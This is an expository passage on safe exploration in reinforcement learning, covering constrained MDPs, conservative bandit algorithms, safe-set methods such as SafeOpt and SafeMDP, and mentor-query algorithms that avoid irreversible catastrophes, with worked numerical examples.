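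With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the second term alone is 40 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The violation in an episode cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 2 million episodes. If every unsafe cost exceeds the threshold by a fixed amount, the long-run growth is much slower, a power of $\log K$.

The constraints can also make it easier to learn which actions earn the most. If they exclude every action with random results, the learner only compares policies in a predictable environment. Zuo and colleagues proved a regret bound with one term for the randomness that remains among safe policies and another for the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions. Their lower bound shows that both are unavoidable. Unsafe actions are hardest to rule out when they lead to a dangerous state very rarely. If an action does so once in a thousand attempts,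 the learner will try it about a thousand times on average before it ends up in the dangerous state and learns that the action is unsafe.

### Rare crashes

Suppose an episode has cost 1 if the agent crashes and 0 otherwise, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. An agent whose expected cost equals this limit in every episode will crash in 100 of 10,000 episodes on average, yet it has zero constraint violation on both the weak and strong measures. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that bumps into shelves, and a CMDP suits such cases well. It also suits limits on fuel, wear or average power consumption, where only the total matters.

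If a crash is a catastrophe, the allowance is far too large. The results for episodic tasks all rely on resets, so they assume that a crash has no effect after its episode ends. If a crash destroyed the agent, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 episodes. To keep the chance of any crash in 10,000 episodes to about 1%, the designer would have to set the limit at one in a million per episode.

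With a limit that small, the learner can hardly check whether it is complying. Even for a fixed policy, confirming with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once in a million episodes would take about 3 million episodes without a crash, 300 times as many as the agent is supposed to run. The relaxed guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the bound of Liu and colleagues is then on the order of $10^{18}$ episodes. In theory, the strict guarantee needs at least $10^{14}$ times as many episodes as the relaxed one, because the Slater gap cannot exceed the limit.

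The designer could instead forbid crashes by setting $b=0$. The Slater gap is then zero, so the bounds that divide by it no longer apply. The linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues require only that some policy satisfy the constraint, so their guarantee still holds. But with a limit of zero, the strong violation is the expected number of crashes, and a bound of order $\sqrt K$ again allows on the order of 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes.

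The lottery in S-OPS works sensibly under a strict limit. If the limit on crash probability is one in a million, the baseline never crashes, and an untested candidate might crash every time, the learner tries the candidate in one episode in a million. Over 10,000 episodes, it has a 1% chance of trying the candidate at all. With a limit of zero, no policy has any margin, and the learner never leaves the baseline.

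## Staying near what is known to be safe

S-OPS stays within its cost limit by falling back on a policy known to be safe. Other researchers have used such prior knowledge in two ways. In conservative exploration, the learner's total reward must never fall far below that of a baseline policy, but the learner may try anything whose possible losses are covered by the reward it has already collected. In safe-set exploration, the learner starts from a few states or settings known to be safe and visits a new one only after nearby measurements have shown that it is safe too. Conservative exploration suits problems where earlier gains can make up for a loss, as when a company tests web pages, while safe-set exploration suits problems where a single mistake can be permanent, as when a rover drives near a crater.

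### A floor under total earnings

Wu and colleagues set out to protect the company that must always have earned at least 90% of what its present web page would have brought in. Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the present page (the baseline arm), let $\mu_{I_s}$ be the average reward of the arm the learner plays in round $s$, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of earnings the company is willing to lose. The constraint is

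$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t.$$

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each play of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. If the baseline's average reward is 0.5 and the permitted loss is 10%, each baseline play adds 0.05, and each trial of an arm that gives no reward uses up 0.45. Nine baseline plays therefore add enough to the budget for one trial of an arm that might give no reward.

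The Conservative UCB algorithm adds this check to UCB. Suppose there is one new page, the learner knows the baseline's average exactly, and $\delta=0.05$. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner calculates a confidence interval for the new page. If the upper end is above 0.5, UCB would show the new page.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible total if it does so, counting 0.5 for each baseline play and the lower end of the interval (or zero, if that is higher) for each trial of the new page, including the one it is considering.
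3. If this total is at least $0.45t$, it shows the new page. Otherwise it shows the baseline.

In round 1, the lowest plausible total is zero, which is below 0.45, so the learner plays the baseline. After nine baseline plays, the total is 4.5, exactly the floor for round 10, and the learner tries the new page. The simple confidence formula from the first section gives a margin of error of 2.45 after one trial, so the lower end of the interval stays at zero whatever the visitor does. The learner therefore needs nine more baseline plays before the next trial.

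If the new page's observed average is 0.6 throughout, this pattern continues for about 92 trials, or 920 rounds. The lower end then rises above zero, and each trial requires fewer baseline plays. After a total of about 1,465 baseline plays, the learner never needs the baseline again. Those plays add about 147 to the regret, although the learner was never really at risk of falling below the floor, because every trial of a page that averages 0.6 raises the true budget.

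If the new page earns nothing, the learner gives up on it after about 143 trials, around round 1,430. By then it has lost 10% of its earnings, as the constraint allows. Ordinary UCB with the same confidence intervals would also make about 143 trials, but in the first 143 rounds. In this example the constraint spreads out the bad trials without reducing their number. That helps a company that needs steady income, but if each trial injured somebody, the constraint would not reduce the number of injuries.

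### The price of the floor

With $K$ arms besides the baseline, the regret of Conservative UCB over $n$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $L$ is a logarithmic factor from the confidence intervals, equal to $2\log(Kn^3/\delta)$ in the simple version. The first term is the usual regret of UCB and the second is the penalty for caution.

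We can bound the penalty by looking at the last round in which the learner plays the baseline. At that point, its savings of $\alpha\mu_0$ per baseline round must total less than the losses it can't yet rule out on the other arms, or it would have explored instead. Because UCB soon stops playing bad arms, those possible losses are at most of order $L/\Delta_0$ per arm, where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best arm. Dividing their total by $\alpha\mu_0$ bounds the number of baseline plays. Each play adds $\Delta_0$ to the regret, so the $\Delta_0$ in the denominator cancels.

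A penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues proved that, apart from some extreme settings, any algorithm that respects the floor has an expected regret in some environment of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\},$$

with the constants rounded. This matches the upper bound up to constants and the factor $L$. It holds even if the learner only has to respect the floor in the final round, so in the worst case, enforcing the floor throughout adds little regret to enforcing it once.

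The simplest alternative, called BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until it has built up enough slack in the safety constraint to cover UCB's worst-case regret over the whole horizon, and then runs UCB without further checks. The initial phase lasts about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times that worst-case regret, so the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding a separate term to it. With four new arms, 10,000 rounds, $\delta=1/n$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$, the phase would last about 13,500 rounds if we ignore constants, so the learner would never start exploring. With a million rounds, the phase would last about 160,000.

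Wu and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with a baseline that had an average reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They varied $\alpha$ with the horizon fixed at 10,000 rounds, and varied the horizon with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1. Each point on their graphs averages about 4,000 runs. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, and not knowing the baseline's average in advance made little difference. BudgetFirst had to build up a large reserve before it could explore. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm, had low regret but fell below the floor in early rounds because it is designed to meet the floor only at the end.

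The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict these results. For 10,000 rounds at $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty term is about 6,100 before constants, but a learner that never leaves the baseline loses only 1,000. The lower bound is 28. The simulation is better evidence that the method works at this scale, though it covers only one set of five arms, and the baseline was already the second best.

### Less caution, or a stricter floor

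Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, studied why Conservative UCB plays the baseline for so long. They simulated a version that could check the true budget instead of a pessimistic estimate, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. Most of the extra regret therefore came from the estimate rather than the floor itself, as in the example where the new page averages 0.6.

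Garcelon and colleagues fix this with two changes. First, they put a single margin around the total reward from all exploration. This is usually tighter than the margin in Conservative UCB, which adds up a separate worst case for each arm, as though every arm's results had overstated its true value at once. Second, their learner picks the most promising arm that keeps total reward above the floor, which may be a moderately uncertain one, rather than choosing only between the baseline and the arm UCB ranks highest. They also studied a manager who checks the floor only every few days, and proved that the constraint adds less regret as the checks become rarer.

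Companies often have different information about each visitor, so the best page may differ between visitors. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, assumed that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the visitor and the page, with unknown weights. Their learner keeps a set of plausible weights and explores only if the floor would hold for all of them. The penalty for caution then stays below a constant however long the learner runs, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues grows slowly with $n$. It stays bounded because a learner that has found good actions adds to its budget every round, while its uncertainty about its total reward grows only roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

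These guarantees concern average rewards and hold with high probability, but a start-up with a debt payment due needs the money itself. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) therefore applies the floor to the rewards the learner has actually received and requires it to hold with certainty. Before each trial, the learner checks whether its earnings so far would still reach the floor if the trial paid nothing. Here is one possible start with the same baseline and an arm that pays 0 or 1.

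| Rounds | Choice | Reward | Total earned | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | baseline | 0.5 each | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | new arm | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | new arm | 0 | 5.5 | 4.95 |
| 12 | new arm | 0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 13–19 | baseline | 0.5 each | 9.0 | 8.55 |
| 20 | new arm | 0 or 1 | 9.0 or 10.0 | 9.0 |

The success in round 10 immediately allows two more trials, whereas Conservative UCB would not count it. The rule is stricter and less wasteful, and Du and colleagues proved that its penalty does not grow with the horizon either. The certainty depends on assuming that rewards are never negative and that the baseline's reward is always a known amount, or at least within a known positive range.

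### When a trial spoils the baseline

A failed trial in a bandit problem doesn't change what the baseline earns afterwards, but in an MDP it may leave the agent in a state where the baseline policy also does badly. Suppose the operator of the first factory machine uses gentle running as the baseline, earning 1 per step, and may lose at most 10% of the baseline's total reward. Running the machine hard earns 2 but breaks it half the time, and the repair on the next step gives −3. An operator who checked only the immediate reward would approve a hard run at any time, since 2 is more than 1. But the expected total over the two steps is only 1, against a floor of 1.8, so the operator needs eight gentle steps first to cover the shortfall. An operator who doesn't know how often the machine breaks would have to assume that it will break, and would need 28 gentle steps first.

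Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered several ways to define the floor in this setting. Comparing the long-run averages of the policies would ignore what the agent loses while it moves from one policy's usual states to another's. Comparing actual rewards would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall below the baseline through bad luck. An average over every way the learning process might have gone would be fair, but the agent sees only one run and can't estimate it. They settled on

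$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\;\Big|\;\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big]\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\;\Big|\;\pi_b\Big]\qquad\text{for every step } t,$$

where $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$ are the policies the agent actually chose and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. Both sides start from the same initial state, so the right side describes a world in which the agent never explored.

CUCRL2 takes an optimistic policy from UCRL2 and evaluates it pessimistically, using the least favourable MDP that fits the data. It also subtracts an allowance for possible losses from each policy change. If the resulting total still meets the required minimum, the agent follows the optimistic policy for a while. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. The regret grows as $\sqrt T$, as in UCRL2, but the agent may follow the baseline for on the order of $\sqrt T$ steps, many more than in the bandit problem. When the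 task has resets, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

The guarantee without resets assumes that *every* policy eventually reaches every state, which is stronger than the finite diameter behind UCRL2, where only *some* policy has to lead back from each state. The stronger assumption matters because a pessimistic evaluation has to account for how long a bad policy could leave the agent in a bad region. The bound includes the longest time that the worst policy could take to reach a state. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative exploration requires this assumption.

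One experiment compared CUCRL2 with UCRL2 on a stock-control problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in exploration, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It never exceeded the permitted loss relative to the baseline. UCRL2 exceeded it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the permitted loss was small. The experiment shows the method in a setting where errors are recoverable, since an overstocked warehouse eventually sells its stock.

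### Losses that savings cannot cover

Like regret, the budget allows enough small gains to offset any loss. If an arm could lose 100 in one round, an agent that saves 0.05 per baseline play would need about 2,000 such plays before it could try that arm. This may be a sensible rule for a company, but if the loss of 100 represents a death, the same rule would allow a hospital to risk one after treating 2,000 patients without incident.

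The budget also permits permanent errors late in the run. In the version of Heaven or Hell where a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, suppose the agent may lose 10% of the safe total over 10,000 steps. After 9,000 safe steps it has collected 4,500, which is the minimum required for the whole run, so it can try the unknown action. If that leads to Hell, the agent collects nothing more but still meets the requirement. If it leads to Heaven, the agent gains 500 over the safe action, compared with the 5,000 it would have gained by going there at the start. An agent without a fixed end date could never take this risk, because in Hell its shortfall would eventually exceed the allowed loss.

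### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, without reference to reward. Its example is a person learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough to land safely by shutting off the motor. The paper calls an environment ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", which is the communicating condition from earlier sections and is weaker than the assumption behind CUCRL2. A helicopter that can crash does not meet this condition, so the paper requires the agent to explore only where it can probably still return to its starting state.

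In their definition, someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $q$ if some single return policy would then bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least $q$. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. In a communicating MDP, every policy is safe at every level.

They considered and rejected three simpler definitions of safety. The first labels individual actions as safe or unsafe, but an action with a small risk of a crash may be acceptable once and not a hundred times. The second requires only that a way home exist in every possible world. Suppose the way out of a valley is either the left path or the right one, with equal probability, and the other is a dead end that the agent cannot leave. A way home exists in both cases, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking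 it. Under the third, the agent plans with average probabilities. Suppose a bank of sand is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions, so the calculated chance of getting home is never too high. It first finds the best return policy from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps the calculated chance above the required level. For a bank that is climbable with probability 0.9, the algorithm calculates only a 0.8 chance of return, which doubles the probability of failure. They also observed this doubling in their experiments.

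A simulated rover explored a real height map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Its score was the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain. An ordinary explorer with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The safe explorer scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A version that planned with the uncorrected average model did as badly as the ordinary explorer, even at 0.98. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more by keeping it from getting stuck.

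The required safety level applies to each plan separately, and the agent makes a new plan after every step, so small risks can still accumulate over a run.

### How a safe set grows

SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, searches over settings rather than journeys. For example, an engineer may need to tune a robot's controller without trying settings that make the robot crash. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists what the method requires: a safety value for each setting that must stay above a threshold, at least one setting known to be safe, and a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the safety value can change between neighbouring settings. The learner models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untried ones.

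*A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes the algorithm step by step. The learner updates its confidence intervals and extends the safe set to every setting that the smoothness limit guarantees is safe. Within this set, it finds the settings that might be the best ("maximizers") and those that might enlarge the set if tested ("expanders"). It then tests whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

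We can trace by hand how a safe set grows in a row of ten settings with these true safety values, where any value below zero means a crash.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The learner knows that setting 0 is safe and that the value changes by at most 1 between neighbouring settings. Suppose that after repeated tests of a setting, the learner's lower bound on its value is 0.1 below the true value.

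1. At setting 0 the lower bound is 2.4. Settings 1 and 2 must then have values of at least 1.4 and 0.4, so both are safe. Setting 3 could be as low as −0.6.
2. At setting 2 the lower bound is 1.5, so setting 3 must be at least 0.5.
3. At setting 3 the lower bound is 1.1, so setting 4 must be at least 0.1.
4. At setting 4 the lower bound is 0.3, so setting 5 could be −0.7. The set stops growing.

The learner has found every setting it could prove safe, without a crash. It never tries settings 5 to 9, although 6 to 9 are safe.

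### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeOpt can switch a controller directly to any setting certified as safe, but a rover has to drive to each new place and back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case with the SafeMDP algorithm. Let $l(s')$ be the lower bound on the safety value of state $s'$, $d(s,s')$ the distance between two states, $c$ the limit on how fast the safety value changes with distance, and $h$ the safety threshold. A new state $s$ must pass three tests before the agent may enter it.

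- **Safe:** some state $s'$ in the current set satisfies $l(s')-c\,d(s,s')\ge h$.
- **Reachable:** one action leads to $s$ from a state in the current set.
- **Returnable:** a path leads from $s$ back to the current set and passes only through states that meet the safety test.

Suppose the row of settings is a row of squares on the ground, and a hollow with a safety value of 1.0 lies next to square 3. From the lower bound at square 3, the rover can infer that the hollow's value is at least 0.1, and it can slide in with one move. If the sides are too steep to climb, the hollow fails the third test, and the rover stays out even though nothing there would damage it. If another path leads out of the hollow, the rover can enter once it has certified every square on that path.

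SafeMDP repeats these tests after each measurement. It then picks the most uncertain square among those that might enlarge the set and drives there by the shortest safe route. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and in finite time certifies every state that it could certify with measurements of a given accuracy. This probability covers the whole run, whereas the level in Moldovan and Abbeel's method applies to one plan at a time. SafeMDP also needs less computation, because it assesses safety separately from planning routes. However, it assumes that actions have no randomness and that the agent knows in advance where each one leads, so only the safety values are unknown.

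Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a patch of Mars 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. Within 525 measurements, the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and avoided both the hill and the crater. Without the return test, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe way onward. When only the safety test was removed, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders was safe but covered much less ground.

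But the experiment does not test the theorem. With $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's confidence margin after 100 measurements is hundreds of standard deviations wide under ordinary conditions, and a rover that used it would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues instead used a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, which in the model leaves an 8% chance that a given value lies below its lower bound. They partly compensated by setting the slope threshold at 25 degrees, though the rover could climb 30. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. On unknown terrain, a designer could not check such tuning before the rover set off.

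### Where smoothness fails

In the row of ten settings, suppose the engineer believes that the value changes by at most 0.5 between neighbours, but the true limit is close to 1. From the measurement at setting 3, the learner wrongly concludes that the value at setting 5 is at least 0.1, tries that setting and crashes. If the engineer cautiously assumes a limit of 2, the safe set stops at setting 2. The learner cannot discover the right limit through safe trials, because the largest changes may lie in the region it has not entered.

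Some versions don't require a stated limit on how fast the function can change. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) treats a setting as safe if the model's confidence interval lies above the safety threshold. This still relies on an assumption about smoothness, because the model's parameters determine how quickly the interval widens with distance from previous measurements. If the true function varies faster than the model allows, the intervals are too narrow and the learner can treat an unsafe setting as safe.

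Smoothness is a plausible assumption for slopes, temperatures and motor gains. It is much less plausible for a file system, where a command that lists a directory may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes it. The learner also needs a graded signal. A rover can measure that the ground is getting steeper before it slips, but an agent that observes only "accident" or "no accident" gets the same reading one step from an accident as it does a mile away.

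Even when every assumption holds, the method finds only the best option it can reach through safe ones. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adopts this as the natural objective, since no algorithm with the same information could safely guarantee more. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the idea to more complicated physical systems and proves a similar result: the agent explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a set tolerance. In the row of ten settings, the best reachable value is 2.5 at setting 0, while setting 9 has a value of 3.1. If the same number also measures performance, the learner loses 0.6 per trial, so its regret against the true best setting is never sublinear. Another safe starting point at setting 8 would remove the loss, but the learner cannot find one by itself without crossing settings it cannot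 certify as safe.

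## Asking for help: guarantees when errors are permanent

In the row of ten settings, anyone who knew that setting 8 was safe could have told the learner, which could then have found the best setting without a crash. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that for any task a person can perform, the knowledge needed to avoid traps already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down in advance, so the agent can instead ask a mentor while it works. Theorists try to establish how few questions an agent can ask and still avoid permanent errors.

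### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. At each of $T$ steps the agent sees a state $s_t$ and either picks an action $a_t$ or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows the agent what that policy would do. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

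$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of survival and the agent's give 95%, the regret is 0.04. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes the payoffs, because in real life we see whether a car crashed but not how likely it was to crash.

Sublinear regret, the usual target, is too weak when errors are permanent. Suppose the agent's risk on each of $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt T$. The average risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, but with 10,000 steps the risk is 1% per step and the chance of surviving them all is about $2\times10^{-44}$. Even a risk of $1/T$ per step, which adds up to 1, leaves about a 37% chance of survival. For the agent to become as safe as a perfectly safe mentor, the *total* added risk has to go to zero as $T$ grows. This condition is called subconstant regret.

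This is possible, even though total risk never falls during a run, because an agent that knows it will run for longer can follow stricter rules from the first step. The agent therefore has to know $T$ in advance. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues suggest the standard remedy for an unknown $T$, restarting with a doubled horizon whenever the last one runs out. But it is hard to see how this could preserve subconstant regret, because the risk from the first short run stays in the total no matter how many longer runs follow.

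### Why a few questions are not enough

A mentor alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret goes to 1. This means there are problems in which the agent is nearly certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

To see why, let the states be random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide this range into a million equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle, where its payoff dips to $1-5\times10^{-7}$. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the correct action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk, so an answer in one section carries no information about any other.

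Suppose the agent runs for 100 million steps and asks 10,000 questions. At least 99% of the sections never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 49.5 million wrong steps, each with an average risk of $2.5\times10^{-7}$. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of survival is $e^{-12.4}$, or about 4 in a million.

In this example, the proof uses about a million sections, roughly the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps. The agent could ask about every section if there were fewer sections than questions. With as many sections as steps, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was wrong on every step would survive with probability at least 61%. The result holds even if the agent knows beforehand which states it will meet and how steeply the risk can change.

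### Two assumptions that rescue the agent

The first assumption is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar state:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

With $L=1$, copying the mentor's action from a state 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. SafeOpt relied on a similar smoothness limit, but it measured a safety value at each setting and worked outwards from there. This agent has no such measurements and can only copy the mentor's actions.

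Local generalization is not enough by itself, since the construction with a million sections satisfies it. The agent fails there because the mentor's policy could be any of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two standard measures of simplicity for classes of policies with two actions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an adversary who picks the states can force on the best possible learner.

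For example, suppose a driver brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle is below some threshold. A driver who brakes at one distance also brakes at every smaller distance, so the class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing distances in the middle of the range that is still uncertain. The guarantees hold for any sequence of states if the Littlestone dimension is finite. They also hold if the VC dimension is finite and the states are "$\sigma$-smooth", meaning that no set of states is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. This stops the adversary from choosing individual difficult states.

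Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no errors. Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm with a sublinear number of queries can ensure this in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth states.

### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm in *Safe Learning* combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar states. The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following.

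1. It proposes an action, choosing each one with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It looks through its record for the most similar state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
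4. On a small random fraction of steps, whether the state is familiar or not, it also uses the mentor's answer to update the weights. It multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by $1/e$, or about 0.37, and rescales the weights.

The test might work as follows for a car learning to brake. Distances are scaled between 0 and 1, the human driver brakes when the distance is below 0.30, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. This example omits the random updates.

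| Distance to obstacle | Proposed action | Nearest matching answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | continue | none | asks; driver continues |
| 0.78 | continue | 0.80 | continues without asking |
| 0.77 | brake | none | asks; driver continues |
| 0.28 | continue | 0.77 | asks; driver brakes |
| 0.32 | brake | 0.28 | brakes without asking |

The last step is an error, because the driver would have continued at 0.32. But the car copied the driver's action from a state 0.04 away, so by local generalization the error adds at most $0.04L$ to the risk. The test depends on the proposed action as well as the state. At 0.77, for example, the car had already seen a similar state but had never seen the driver brake in one.

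Questions in unfamiliar states limit how much harm any single error can do, while the random questions limit how many errors the agent makes. Without them, it could keep repeating a mistake in a state it considered familiar. The total added risk is at most the number of errors times $L\varepsilon$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or anything about the payoffs, so the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization.

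### Three reductions to an MDP with traps

*Avoiding Catastrophe* ends with the open problem of whether there is an algorithm for an MDP with traps and no resets whose regret and number of questions are both sublinear. *Safe Learning* (Plaut et al., final version 2026) proves that there is one under the two assumptions above. The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

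The easiest problem is ordinary prediction. At every step the learner guesses the mentor's action and then sees the right answer, and its guesses have no lasting consequences. If the mentor's policy is in a known class with Littlestone dimension $d$, standard algorithms make at most $d$ errors. If the class instead has VC dimension $d$ and the states are $\sigma$-smooth, they make on the order of $d\log T+1/\sigma$ errors over $T$ steps.

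The first reduction removes most of the feedback. The learner sees the right answer on about $k$ randomly chosen steps and learns only from those. Because these steps are a random sample, its error rate on them reflects its error rate on the rest. Over all $T$ steps, it therefore makes at most about $T/k$ times as many errors as the original algorithm would make in $k$ steps. If $k$ is 1% of $T$, that factor is 100.

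The second reduction adds the test for unfamiliar states, so that each error adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of a catastrophe. In a state space with $n$ dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set

$$k=T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon=T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then makes $T/k=T^{1/(2n+2)}$ errors, and each causes a loss of $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. The number of errors grows with $T$, but the loss from each one shrinks faster, so the total loss is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which goes to zero.

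The third reduction proves that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Regret now compares two runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, regret grows at every later step. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities, so copying an action from a state at distance $\delta$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\delta$.

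We can picture the argument by running the mentor and the agent side by side with the same luck. Each error has at most a small chance of taking the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Suppose we call any such departure a catastrophe, and let $R$ be the bound on the total chance of one. If there is no departure, the two runs visit the same states. If there is one, the agent loses at most 1 per step for at most $T$ steps. Worse states therefore add at most $TR$ to the expected regret. Worse immediate rewards add at most another $R$ if the rewards also satisfy local generalization, which gives a total of $(T+1)R$. (A variant of the proof does without the assumption about rewards.)

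This is another reason to require subconstant regret. If $R$ stayed at 10% however long the run, the regret could remain a tenth of the maximum. The argument also assumes that each departure leads to a trap, so nobody has to know where the traps are.

The final theorem bounds both the regret and the number of questions by

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from factors that depend on $L$, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states. According to Plaut and colleagues, it is the first no-regret guarantee for MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. However, "no regret" is relative to the mentor. The agent makes no use of the rewards even when it could observe them, so it has no way to discover that a better policy exists.

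### What the rate means in practice

Dividing the query bound by $T$ gives the fraction of steps on which the agent asks, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For 100 million steps, leaving constants aside, this is about 1% for a one-dimensional state, 10% for three dimensions and 43% for ten. At one step per second, the run would last a little over three years, and the mentor would have to answer about 860 questions a day in one dimension and about 37,000 in ten. Reaching 1% in ten dimensions would take $10^{44}$ steps.

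The same expression, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, gives the scale of the total added risk. In ten dimensions, an agent that asks on 43% of its steps still has a risk bound of 43% before any constants. If we include the logarithmic factor and set $L$, $d$ and $\sigma$ to 1, the bound rises from 1% to about 15% in one dimension. In ten dimensions it is about 8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

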